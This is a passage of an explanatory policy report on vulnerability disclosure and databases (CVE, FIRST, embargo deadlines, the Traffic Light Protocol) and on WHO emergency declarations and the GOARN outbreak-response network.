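The best-documented large search is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected partners look for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself and keeps a public record of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in that record. Of these, only 217 were marked as fixed, and 1,654 were duplicates. VulnCheck could link 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used two of those flaws.

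VulnCheck sells information about flaws, so it isn't a neutral judge. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found that only part of it holds. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without the flaws appearing in the public record, so 442 probably understates what the project has achieved. Even so, the figures for open-source software suggest that people can't check and repair flaws nearly as fast as AI finds them.

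The American government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

Researchers at Cisco's security unit, Talos, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. But programmers are now writing new code faster with AI, and later models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the count could settle well above its 2025 level.

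Talos also found that additions to the KEV catalogue rose by only 37 percent in a year when published flaws rose by 105 percent. But VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. A database that takes three months to add product data now adds it too late for more than half of the flaws that attackers use.

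### European and other alternatives

Most of the world's security tools depend on CVE and the NVD, which both depend on the US government. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that critics call CVE a single point of failure. A funding scare in April 2025 made the risk clear.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as the NIS2 directive requires. It gives each entry a European number and shows any CVE identifier beside it. Luxembourg's response team, CIRCL, runs a more independent system called GCVE, in which approved organisations can issue identifiers without getting numbers from a central office. Some CVE board members set up a non-profit foundation in 2025 that could take over the programme. Japan and China have had national databases for years.

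The case for duplication is that one organisation can carry on when another stops. In May 2024, three months after enrichment at the NVD had almost stopped, CISA began publishing its own severity scores and other details. This could have relieved NIST of much of its work immediately, but NIST's system couldn't show that information came from another agency, and NIST didn't fully use CISA's data until March 2025.

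Duplication also wastes effort. The auditors found at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA did the same task for the same flaw, and put the cost to NIST at about $200,000. That is a small price for a working backup, but the agencies didn't coordinate and even used the same contractor, so they were less independent than they looked.

A more serious objection is that rival databases could give the same flaw different numbers. If a European tool uses one number and an American tool uses another, the hospital has to compare descriptions again. Cross-references prevent this as long as someone keeps them complete. GCVE reduces the risk by adding a short prefix to existing CVE identifiers, so software can translate them automatically. Flaws that have only a GCVE number are harder to match if another authority later gives them a CVE number.

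CISA opposes handing CVE to anyone else, arguing in a statement on the programme's future that private organisations face conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. The argument has some force against a company that sells security products, but a non-profit foundation has no shareholders, and CISA has its own interest in keeping the programme.

Several databases can safely copy the same records and add their own scores, because users can compare the results under one identifier. It is harder for several organizations to issue identifiers without causing confusion. A database that mostly copies CVE records is only a partial backup. If CVE stopped, Europe would still have the old records but would need its own numbering authorities to assign identifiers to the hundreds of new flaws reported each day.

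## Sharing warnings without helping attackers

Anyone, including criminals, can read a CVE record. A person who finds an unrepaired flaw therefore needs to reach the people who can fix it before attackers learn about it. In November 1988, people had no agreed place to send such a warning.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released what is now called the Morris worm. It got into computers by exploiting weaknesses in two common programs and by guessing passwords, and its copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. According to GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the internet then connected just over 60,000 computers, and thousands of them shut down. GAO's 1989 report *Computer Security* lists the lack of a focal point for internet security among the weaknesses that the worm exposed.

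The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) records that someone at Harvard posted a warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning, naming the programs the worm was using. The message took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and by then programmers there had finished taking the worm apart themselves. Many sites had disconnected to protect their machines, which also cut them off from the fixes. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice, got their first fix on Thursday evening and had trouble finding out who had written the fix.

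Programmers had largely removed the worm within 48 hours, partly because experts on the affected operating system happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop and helped the university's staff.

More than 75 researchers and officials met on 8 November to review the response to the worm. Their first recommendation was a coordination centre, because site managers "need a place to report problems and to obtain solutions". They also wanted a way to check who had written a fix, since a fake fix could contain another worm. They acknowledged that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, had stopped the worm, and that any new centre would need that network's trust.

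The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) similarly called for a centre open day and night to receive reports, coordinate solutions and confirm the source of fixes. It recommended a prototype at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as the model, and that prototype became the CERT Coordination Center.

### How response teams come to trust one another

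A national response team serves a whole country, a company team protects one firm and its products, and a sector team serves an industry such as banking. FIRST connects these teams. Suppose a Brazilian bank discovers that a server in Finland is collecting its customers' passwords. The bank's team may know nobody at the Finnish hosting company, but it can use FIRST to find Finland's national team, which knows whom to call.

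In 2018 FIRST had 387 member teams in 83 countries. By January 2026 it had more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

A team that wants to join FIRST needs two existing members to sponsor it, and one of them visits its office. *FIRST Site Visit Documents Overview* (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, 2020) explains that the visit is partly to make sure the team will protect information that other members share. Applicants also have their encryption keys signed so that other teams can check that a message comes from them, which the staff at Los Alamos could not do in 1988.

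A contract could also require secrecy, but it can't undo a leak, and proving who was responsible is often hard. Sponsors who vouch for a careless team damage their own reputation, so they have a reason to look closely at the team.

A sponsorship requirement can exclude a new team in a poor country, which may know nobody who can sponsor it. Politics can also override personal trust. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, although attacks continued to pass through computers in both countries.

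### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of flawed software first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. Suppose a researcher finds that anyone on a hospital's network can change the dose on an infusion pump, and asks a response team to coordinate:

1. The team receives the report through an encrypted channel.
2. It confirms the flaw by reproducing it on the same model of pump.
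3. It contacts the maker's security staff, and any other maker that uses the same code.
4. The maker prepares a fix, which the researcher may test.
5. The maker, the researcher and the team agree on a publication date.
6. On that date the maker releases the fix, and they publish an advisory with the CVE identifier, the affected versions and instructions for users.

Until a fix is available, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, an arrangement known as an embargo. Most researchers also set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw even without a fix, because a maker without a deadline can leave its customers exposed for years.

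For a long time the best-known deadline was the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic each announced shorter deadlines. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the Google team's timetable, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds with its models.

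| Policy | Time before publication | Extra time for users after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days | None fixed |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days before full technical details |

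Some software makers never answer reports of flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 15 days of silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator, and Anthropic intends to publish at the deadline even if the maker still hasn't answered. A maker that is making progress on a fix can ask for 14 more days. But researchers don't always keep to their own deadlines. Anthropic admitted in November that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier.

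If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps victims from protecting themselves. In that case, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.

A flaw is harder to keep secret when it affects many makers. If 50 companies each have a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, and they leak independently, the chance that none leaks is only about 61 percent. Researchers reported Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in most modern processors, in June 2017. The makers kept them secret for seven months, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and worked out enough to force publication six days early. Project Zero had made an exception to its deadline for these flaws, and Silvanovich expects to make others for hardware.

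### Shorter embargoes in the age of AI

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. For example, if the chance that an attacker finds it independently is 2 percent in any 30 days, the chance over 90 days is about 6 percent. If AI raises the 30-day chance to 20 percent, the 90-day chance rises to about 49 percent. A 30-day deadline would lower it to 20 percent, but only if the maker can finish the fix in that time. Otherwise, publication reveals the unfixed flaw to every attacker at once.

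Anthropic reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. Even a hint may be enough to find one. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix, when he knew only roughly what it was about. This raises a concern about a trial that Project Zero began in 2025, in which the team would announce within about a week which product had a newly reported flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025). Attackers would learn less from a product's name than the programmer knew, but they would still learn where to look.

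Some volunteers who maintain free software doubt that embargoes are still worth the work. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with AI. He also worried that maintainers who use public AI services to write a fix might leak the flaw through the services' training data. In a reply, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to Linux kernel and internet name server maintainers who seemed to agree.

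AI also helps attackers after a fix appears. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who compared React's code before and after several security fixes. With a language model's help, he built a working attack in half an hour, a job that used to take experienced specialists days. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework designed for the same purpose.

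Measurements of real attacks are less consistent. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers had exploited 91 percent of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*). Another company, Rapid7, found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. The companies probably count different flaws, and attacks are likely to start sooner when attackers can copy published code.

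Help Net Security's *Attackers are handling off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an estimate by Google's researchers that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in 2025. The figure is negative because attackers often strike before a fix exists, so it can't show how quickly they learn from fixes. Most of the fall came before the AI tools of 2026.

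Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how soon to publish the details of a flaw once a fix is out. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, so withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic waits 30 days to give users time to install the fix. Waiting may hold back less skilled attackers, but it also keeps defenders from using the details to look for break-ins.

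They also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should change the deadline. Anthropic gives makers less time for the most serious flaws. Project Zero uses one deadline for all, because severity affects the harm a flaw can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it. Expected harm depends on both, which favours Anthropic's approach if people can judge severity reliably. A single deadline is easier to automate, which matters more now that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

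Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might also fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

AI should make the shorter deadlines easier to meet. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in security research, finds that by November 2026 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human intervention. But a hospital still has to install the fix on its pumps without interrupting treatment. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a web browser that updates itself and much riskier for medical equipment. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update.

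### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who receive a warning early need to know whether they may pass it on. The Traffic Light Protocol answers this with a label that the sender puts at the top of a message:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender addressed |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
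| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In the infusion pump case, the team might label a call with the maker's engineers RED, an early warning to hospitals AMBER, and the final advisory CLEAR. A hospital would have to ask the team before sharing the early warning more widely.

A British government centre for infrastructure security devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains the common version. It probably spread because it is so easy to adopt. Official secrecy classifications differ between countries and often require security clearance, but a bank in Kenya and a ministry in Japan can both follow a one-word label without signing a contract or buying software. The label has no legal force in itself. A team that ignores it may get no more warnings, but this matters only if the team values them and the sender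 learns of the leak.

### Should the people who help also punish?

A hospital that asks for help after a break-in may have to reveal that it neglected its servers and lost patients' records. If the office that helps it can also fine it, its lawyers will probably advise it to reveal as little as possible. Police may want to preserve machines as evidence when doctors need them back in service. The 1988 review recommended including the police in planning but leaving their participation in response teams optional.

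Many governments separate the roles for these reasons, as aviation does with its confidential reporting system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre promises not to give the data protection regulator anything a victim tells it in confidence unless the victim consents. But Germany's cybersecurity agency both runs a response team and supervises companies.

The FBI secretly entered the network of the Hive ransomware group in 2022 and could see whom the group had attacked, which gave it unusually good evidence on victims' willingness to report. Only about 20 percent had contacted law enforcement. The agency was giving victims free keys to unlock their files, so not reporting could cost them money.

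This shows that many victims avoid the police, but not that they would have called a team with no power to punish. Fear is only one possible reason for staying silent. In British government surveys, organisations that didn't report a breach outside the company most often said it seemed too minor, though that is unlikely to explain why Hive's victims kept quiet.

The same figure is also an argument for making reporting compulsory. If four out of five victims keep quiet, a voluntary system misses most attacks, and the next victims get no warning. Some companies also hide breaches deliberately. In 2016 Uber paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet about stolen data on 57 million people, while a US regulator was investigating an earlier breach. A US jury later convicted Uber's security chief of obstructing that investigation.

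Organizations report more incidents when the law requires it. Britain's data protection regulator received about four times as many breach reports in the year after EU law made reporting compulsory in May 2018. Most needed no further action, so the regulator also had many more minor cases to read.

Another risk of compulsory reporting is that a government could use unrepaired flaws for spying. Since September 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. When Alibaba's cloud company reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache without promptly telling the ministry, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months. Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies get access to such reports.

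Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by requiring victims to report to a response team and limiting what regulators may do with the report. Reporting laws with fixed deadlines increasingly work this way. Their success depends on victims trusting those limits, and victims have less reason to trust them when the team and the regulator share an office.

### Sharing viruses and getting vaccines

Vaccines are scarce at the start of a pandemic, so a country that shares a dangerous virus may have to wait behind richer buyers for them. A person who reports a software flaw, by contrast, normally benefits from the repair because the software maker can copy it for every customer at almost no cost.

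Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories in early 2007, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The health minister objected that Indonesians probably couldn't afford it. The refusal made it harder for other countries to track changes in the virus, but it gave Indonesia bargaining power. In 2011 WHO's members agreed that manufacturers using the shared samples would promise some of their pandemic vaccines or other benefits in return. The agreement covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

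The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement leaves the detailed terms to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign the agreement.

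Genetic data makes those terms harder to settle. A Chinese scientist's team published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days, without a sample. A country that controls only the physical samples therefore has less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Poorer countries have asked for binding terms to cover the use of sequences as well as samples. Researchers and companies worry that registration and contracts would slow work that depends on free access.

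Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for the annex. In July, WHO (2026) reported progress but said the talks had to continue. WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) lists another round for 2 to 13 November, and the talks will probably run into 2027. Until countries adopt the annex and bring the agreement into force, a country that shares a new coronavirus or Ebola strain has no claim under the agreement to the vaccines that others make from that strain.

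## Deciding when to declare an international emergency

WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an event meets the three criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC): it is extraordinary, threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what governments should do. If they disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. In practice, Directors-General have nearly always asked the committee both questions before declaring an emergency.

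The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster for each event, and at least one should be an expert whom the affected state nominated. WHO's *Emergencies* explains that the committee only advises and the Director-General makes the final decision. In July 2022 nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, and six were in favour. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared one anyway. In 2026 he declared the Ebola emergency before a committee had met, which WHO (2026) describes as a first.

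A declaration comes with temporary recommendations. These may, for example, advise the affected country to isolate patients and screen departing travellers, and advise other countries on border measures. They are not binding, and they don't give WHO money or the right to enter a country. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the committee has to keep meeting. Even if renewed, they cannot continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO has kept renewing its advice on polio since 2014, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

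After consulting the committee and the affected states, the Director-General ends an emergency when the event no longer fits the definition, even if the disease is still spreading. COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a week when its emergency ended in May 2023. After an emergency ends, WHO can issue standing recommendations for the longer term, as it did for mpox.

### Nine declarations and three refusals

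The table measures the gap from the first official notice or international alert to the declaration.

| Emergency | First notice | Declared | Gap in days | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | August 2010 |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | – | Continuing |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | March 2016 |
| Zika and neurological disorders | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | November 2016 |
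| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, many countries | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new strain in Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | September 2025 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Continuing |

Some of these dates are debatable. Zika and mpox were already circulating when the events that led to their emergencies began. The date for COVID-19 is when WHO found a public statement, not when China notified WHO. WHO's regional office for Africa dates the 2026 Ebola declaration to 16 May, one day before WHO's formal statement.

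The three longest gaps were all for outbreaks in Africa. In 2018, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika and suggested that officials act faster when American citizens fall ill, but three cases are too few to establish this. Influenza also spreads between continents much faster than Ebola, which is a good reason to declare an influenza emergency sooner.

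Committees also considered three events that were never declared emergencies. The longest case was Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a new coronavirus disease first reported to WHO in September 2012. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) counts ten meetings about it between 2013 and 2015. By then an outbreak in South Korea had infected 186 people and killed 38. At its last meeting the committee warned that the world remained at significant risk, but it did not recommend declaring an emergency. One reason it had given was that the virus was not spreading steadily among people outside hospitals. MERS never caused a pandemic, but that doesn't prove the committee judged the risk correctly.

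The other two were yellow fever in Angola and Congo in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in Congo from May to July 2018. No committee met for some serious events, including the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010.

### West Africa, 2014

WHO published Guinea's notification of Ebola on 23 March 2014. By late spring the disease had clearly spread internationally, reaching Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, after a traveller had carried the virus to Nigeria. It found that the epidemic met all three criteria, and WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

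Internal emails that journalists obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency over Ebola in June 2014. They worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their countries' economies. These concerns were legitimate, but by June Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone plainly could not stop the epidemic alone.

*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help should become a primary condition for declaring an international emergency. That test would have favoured an earlier declaration in 2014. It would also make many ordinary outbreaks in poor countries candidates for a declaration, when those countries mostly need money and staff.

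### Eastern Congo, 2018 to 2019

When Ebola broke out in a conflict zone in eastern Congo, the committee advised three times against declaring an emergency. In October 2018 it said that an emergency "should not be declared at this time". In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in declaring one, although benefit is not among the legal criteria. By its third meeting, on 14 June, infected people had crossed into Uganda and more than 1,400 people had died. The committee acknowledged that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but still concluded that it did not meet all three criteria.

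Members feared that a declaration would lead other countries to close borders and airlines to cancel flights, which would hurt the economy and make it harder to bring in staff and supplies. Unlike in 2014, a large response was already under way and health workers had an effective vaccine, so a declaration would have added less.

On 14 July laboratories confirmed a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border with an international airport. Three days later the committee recommended a declaration and Tedros made one. The committee also said the world should take notice and redouble its efforts. But governments had needed to do that for months, and the Goma case raised the risk of spread more than it affected whether the event was extraordinary.

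### COVID-19, January 2020

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by one of the committee's 15 members, describes its deliberations. The committee met on 22 January, lacked enough information from China to decide, and met again the next day. Members were almost equally divided, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. It also complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. A week later, with more cases in other countries, it recommended a declaration, and Tedros declared the emergency the same day.

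WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 that week, although some of the increase came from more testing. The independent panel that later reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen and took strong measures only after WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March. That was 41 days after WHO declared an international emergency, the highest alarm then available under the regulations.

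### How committees explain their advice

Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements that committees issued between 2009 and early 2020 and recorded which of the three criteria each cited, explicitly or implicitly. The first Zika statement recommended a declaration without mentioning any of them. The yellow fever committee described a risk to other states and a need for more international support but did not recommend a declaration.

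Committees also interpreted the same criterion in opposite ways. They treated the need for an international response as a reason to declare an emergency over swine flu, polio and West African Ebola, but argued that the Ebola outbreak of May 2018 did not need a declaration because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends this work to 101 statements up to November 2023. The statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency ten months later contained no comparable discussion.

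The two studies disagree about the first declaration, for swine flu. Mullen and colleagues report that the committee considered the outbreak extraordinary, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this. Classifying such statements evidently takes judgement too. Both studies leave out what members said in private, so they are stronger evidence that committees explained their decisions poorly than that they reasoned poorly.

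Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees include experts in health law and address each criterion in turn, with evidence. This would make it harder to refuse a declaration for reasons outside the regulations, but some of those reasons are sensible. For example, a declaration that stops aid flights can do more harm than good, and a committee ought to weigh that. If governments want committees to consider the consequences of a declaration, they should add this to the criteria.

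### Money, action and closed borders

It is hard to tell how much a declaration achieves, because nobody can observe the same outbreak with and without one. The World Bank announced up to $300 million for the Congolese response a week after the July 2019 declaration. But the case in Goma had also alarmed donors, and the government was preparing a new response plan that needed funding.

Money and personnel came slowly in other emergencies. President Barack Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika a week after the February 2016 declaration, and Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September. In West Africa, the largest foreign deployments, including about 3,000 American troops, were announced more than a month after the declaration.

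A declaration seems more useful when people have agreed in advance what it will trigger. IPPS is the secretariat of an international project to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and tests. Its statement *Day Zero* (2026) treated the 2026 Ebola declaration as the start of a 100-day countdown for that work. The countdown sets a common deadline, though it doesn't guarantee that a vaccine will be ready in time.

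Declarations also prompt the border closures that WHO advises against. Dozens of countries barred travellers from the Ebola-affected countries in 2014, and dozens restricted travel from China in early 2020. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) argues that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and obstruct the response. The argument is strong for Ebola, which people rarely spread before they have symptoms, but weaker for a disease like COVID-19, where early restrictions may have given some countries more time to prepare.

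Governments also don't always know what WHO is asking of them. Worsnop and colleagues reviewed the travel and trade advice in committee statements from 2009 to 2023 and found it often difficult to interpret. Clearer advice might improve compliance a little, but a government under pressure from frightened voters can still ignore it without penalty.

### A level above, but none below

Since September 2025 the Director-General has been able to declare that a PHEIC is also a "pandemic emergency". The cause must be a communicable disease, so a chemical leak can't qualify, and the event must meet four conditions:

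1. It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closer international coordination that involves whole governments and societies.

The new level would have helped with one problem in 2020, when governments were left waiting until March for the word "pandemic". Because a high risk is enough, Tedros could have considered declaring a pandemic emergency on 30 January. But Habibi and colleagues note that the legal effects of such a declaration are still largely uncertain, since the most important ones may depend on the unfinished pandemic agreement.

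Adding a higher level above the ordinary declaration does not solve the problem that divided the committee on 23 January. Members who thought the evidence fell just short of an emergency would still have had to choose between declaring one and issuing no alert. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" that would have covered such cases. A higher level may make the ordinary declaration seem less drastic and therefore easier to use early. It may also encourage governments to ignore an ordinary declaration until WHO raises the level.

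*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* treats the new level as a response to complaints about the all-or-nothing alarm, but warns that the new level's conditions overlap with the existing criteria. The change could make the confusion worse if committees interpret the two sets inconsistently.

Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, criticise graded alarms, which add a level below a full emergency declaration. Officials could use this middle level to put off a hard decision, and it could itself lead to travel bans.

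Africa already has a partial alternative. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention can declare a continental emergency, and *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes this power as pivotal for the region. The agency declared one for mpox in August 2024, one day before WHO declared an international emergency. WHO publishes separate risk ratings for the affected country, its region and the world, but these have no legal consequences.

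### Graded scales for computer incidents

Computer security agencies seldom face a yes-or-no choice. The US government has used a six-level scale since 2016, based on the harm an incident is likely to do to public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties:

| Level | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Unproven or inconsequential |
| 1, low | Unlikely |
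| 2, medium | Possible |
| 3, high | Likely to be demonstrable |
| 4, severe | Likely to be significant |
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the government's stability or lives |

At level 3 and above, federal agencies form a joint group to coordinate their response. If ransomware locked one hospital's billing system, officials might rate the incident at level 2 and offer advice. If the same attack then shut emergency departments in several states, officials could raise the rating to level 4 and bring in more agencies, without having to defend an earlier announcement that there was no emergency.

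Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sorts cyber incidents into six categories of severity, which determine who leads the response. Local police may handle an incident in the lowest category, while a national emergency involves ministers. In the year to August 2025 the centre dealt with 429 incidents and placed 204 in the top three categories, including 18 in the second highest. With only one alarm level, it would have had to treat the other 186 either like those 18 or like minor incidents.

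Scales with several alert levels are easier to run inside one government, where the agency that sets the level also directs much of the response and doesn't have to publish the level. WHO's alarms are public, and nearly 200 governments decide for themselves how to react. A health alert below a full emergency would therefore be safest if it triggered specific, modest steps, such as releasing emergency funds and offering to send investigators, rather than general advice to be concerned.

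It would also have to take severity into account. During the swine flu pandemic, WHO had a separate six-phase scale based on how widely a virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. WHO therefore moved to the highest phase in June 2009 for a disease that was mild in most patients, and critics accused it of spreading fear. WHO later abandoned the numbered phases.

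## Sending experts to an outbreak

WHO can offer to send investigators at any level of alarm, but it employs too few specialists to staff the response to a large outbreak alone, so it borrows others through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). The network's more than 310 member institutions include national health agencies, universities, laboratories, UN bodies and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

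### How a mission works

Suppose cholera breaks out in an island country after a cyclone, and the health ministry has nobody who can work out where people are catching it. A GOARN mission would go like this:

1. The ministry and WHO agree on which skills are missing, and the ministry asks for help.
2. WHO's coordinating team posts a request on GOARN's online platform, with details of the outbreak, the expertise needed, the urgency and the likely length of the mission.
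3. A contact person at each member institution looks for suitable colleagues and offers their names.
4. WHO selects an expert and arranges the contract, travel and briefings.
5. In the country, the expert works with WHO's incident management team and the national authorities, under written terms of reference.
6. After four to six weeks the expert usually reports back to WHO and goes home.

GOARN can't send anyone to a government that doesn't want help. Its permanent staff is small, with a support team at WHO's headquarters and technical leads in the six regional offices. A steering committee drawn from the members guides the network.

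The member institution keeps paying the expert's salary and finds someone to do the expert's normal job, while WHO generally covers travel and living costs. This makes missions cheap for WHO, but the institution bears much of the cost and can decline to send the expert.

By April 2025 GOARN had sent more than 3,600 experts to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries, according to WHO. The network is smaller than those totals suggest. Its experts worked about 121,000 days between 2000 and 2024, so it had about 13 people in the field on an average day.

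The most detailed records cover missions to, from and within WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan and Australia. Over those 24 years, 349 people made 408 missions. Half of the missions were for epidemiology and surveillance, and 53 were for laboratory work, the next most common purpose. Experts from other regions made 182 of the missions, and people from the Western Pacific made 120 to other regions.

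The median mission lasted 27 days. A ministry that needs an epidemiologist for six months would therefore need about seven in succession, and each would have to learn the local situation from the start. The supply of experts was also concentrated. Only 64 institutions took part, and Australia provided people for 95 missions. WHO's regional office and GOARN's secretariat provided people for another 63, so about 15 percent of the missions used WHO's own people.

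### The record from Gulu to mpox

GOARN was six months old when laboratory tests confirmed Ebola in Gulu, in northern Uganda, in October 2000. A doctor at a local hospital had raised the alarm, and the Ugandan government led the response. Foreign specialists arrived within days to help with testing, contact tracing and isolating patients. The outbreak ended early in 2001, after 425 people had fallen ill and 224 of them had died. The response's worst failure was in protecting staff. Most of the 22 health workers infected in Gulu caught the virus after isolation wards had opened. WHO's anniversary account credits GOARN with a key role but doesn't give the number of people it sent.

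From March 2003, GOARN experts worked in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Beijing and other cities affected by the SARS epidemic. WHO counted about 115 experts at the time, whereas the Western Pacific records list 78 missions. The two figures probably cover different places and kinds of work. WHO also used the network to link 11 laboratories, which compared results daily and identified the new coronavirus within about a month.

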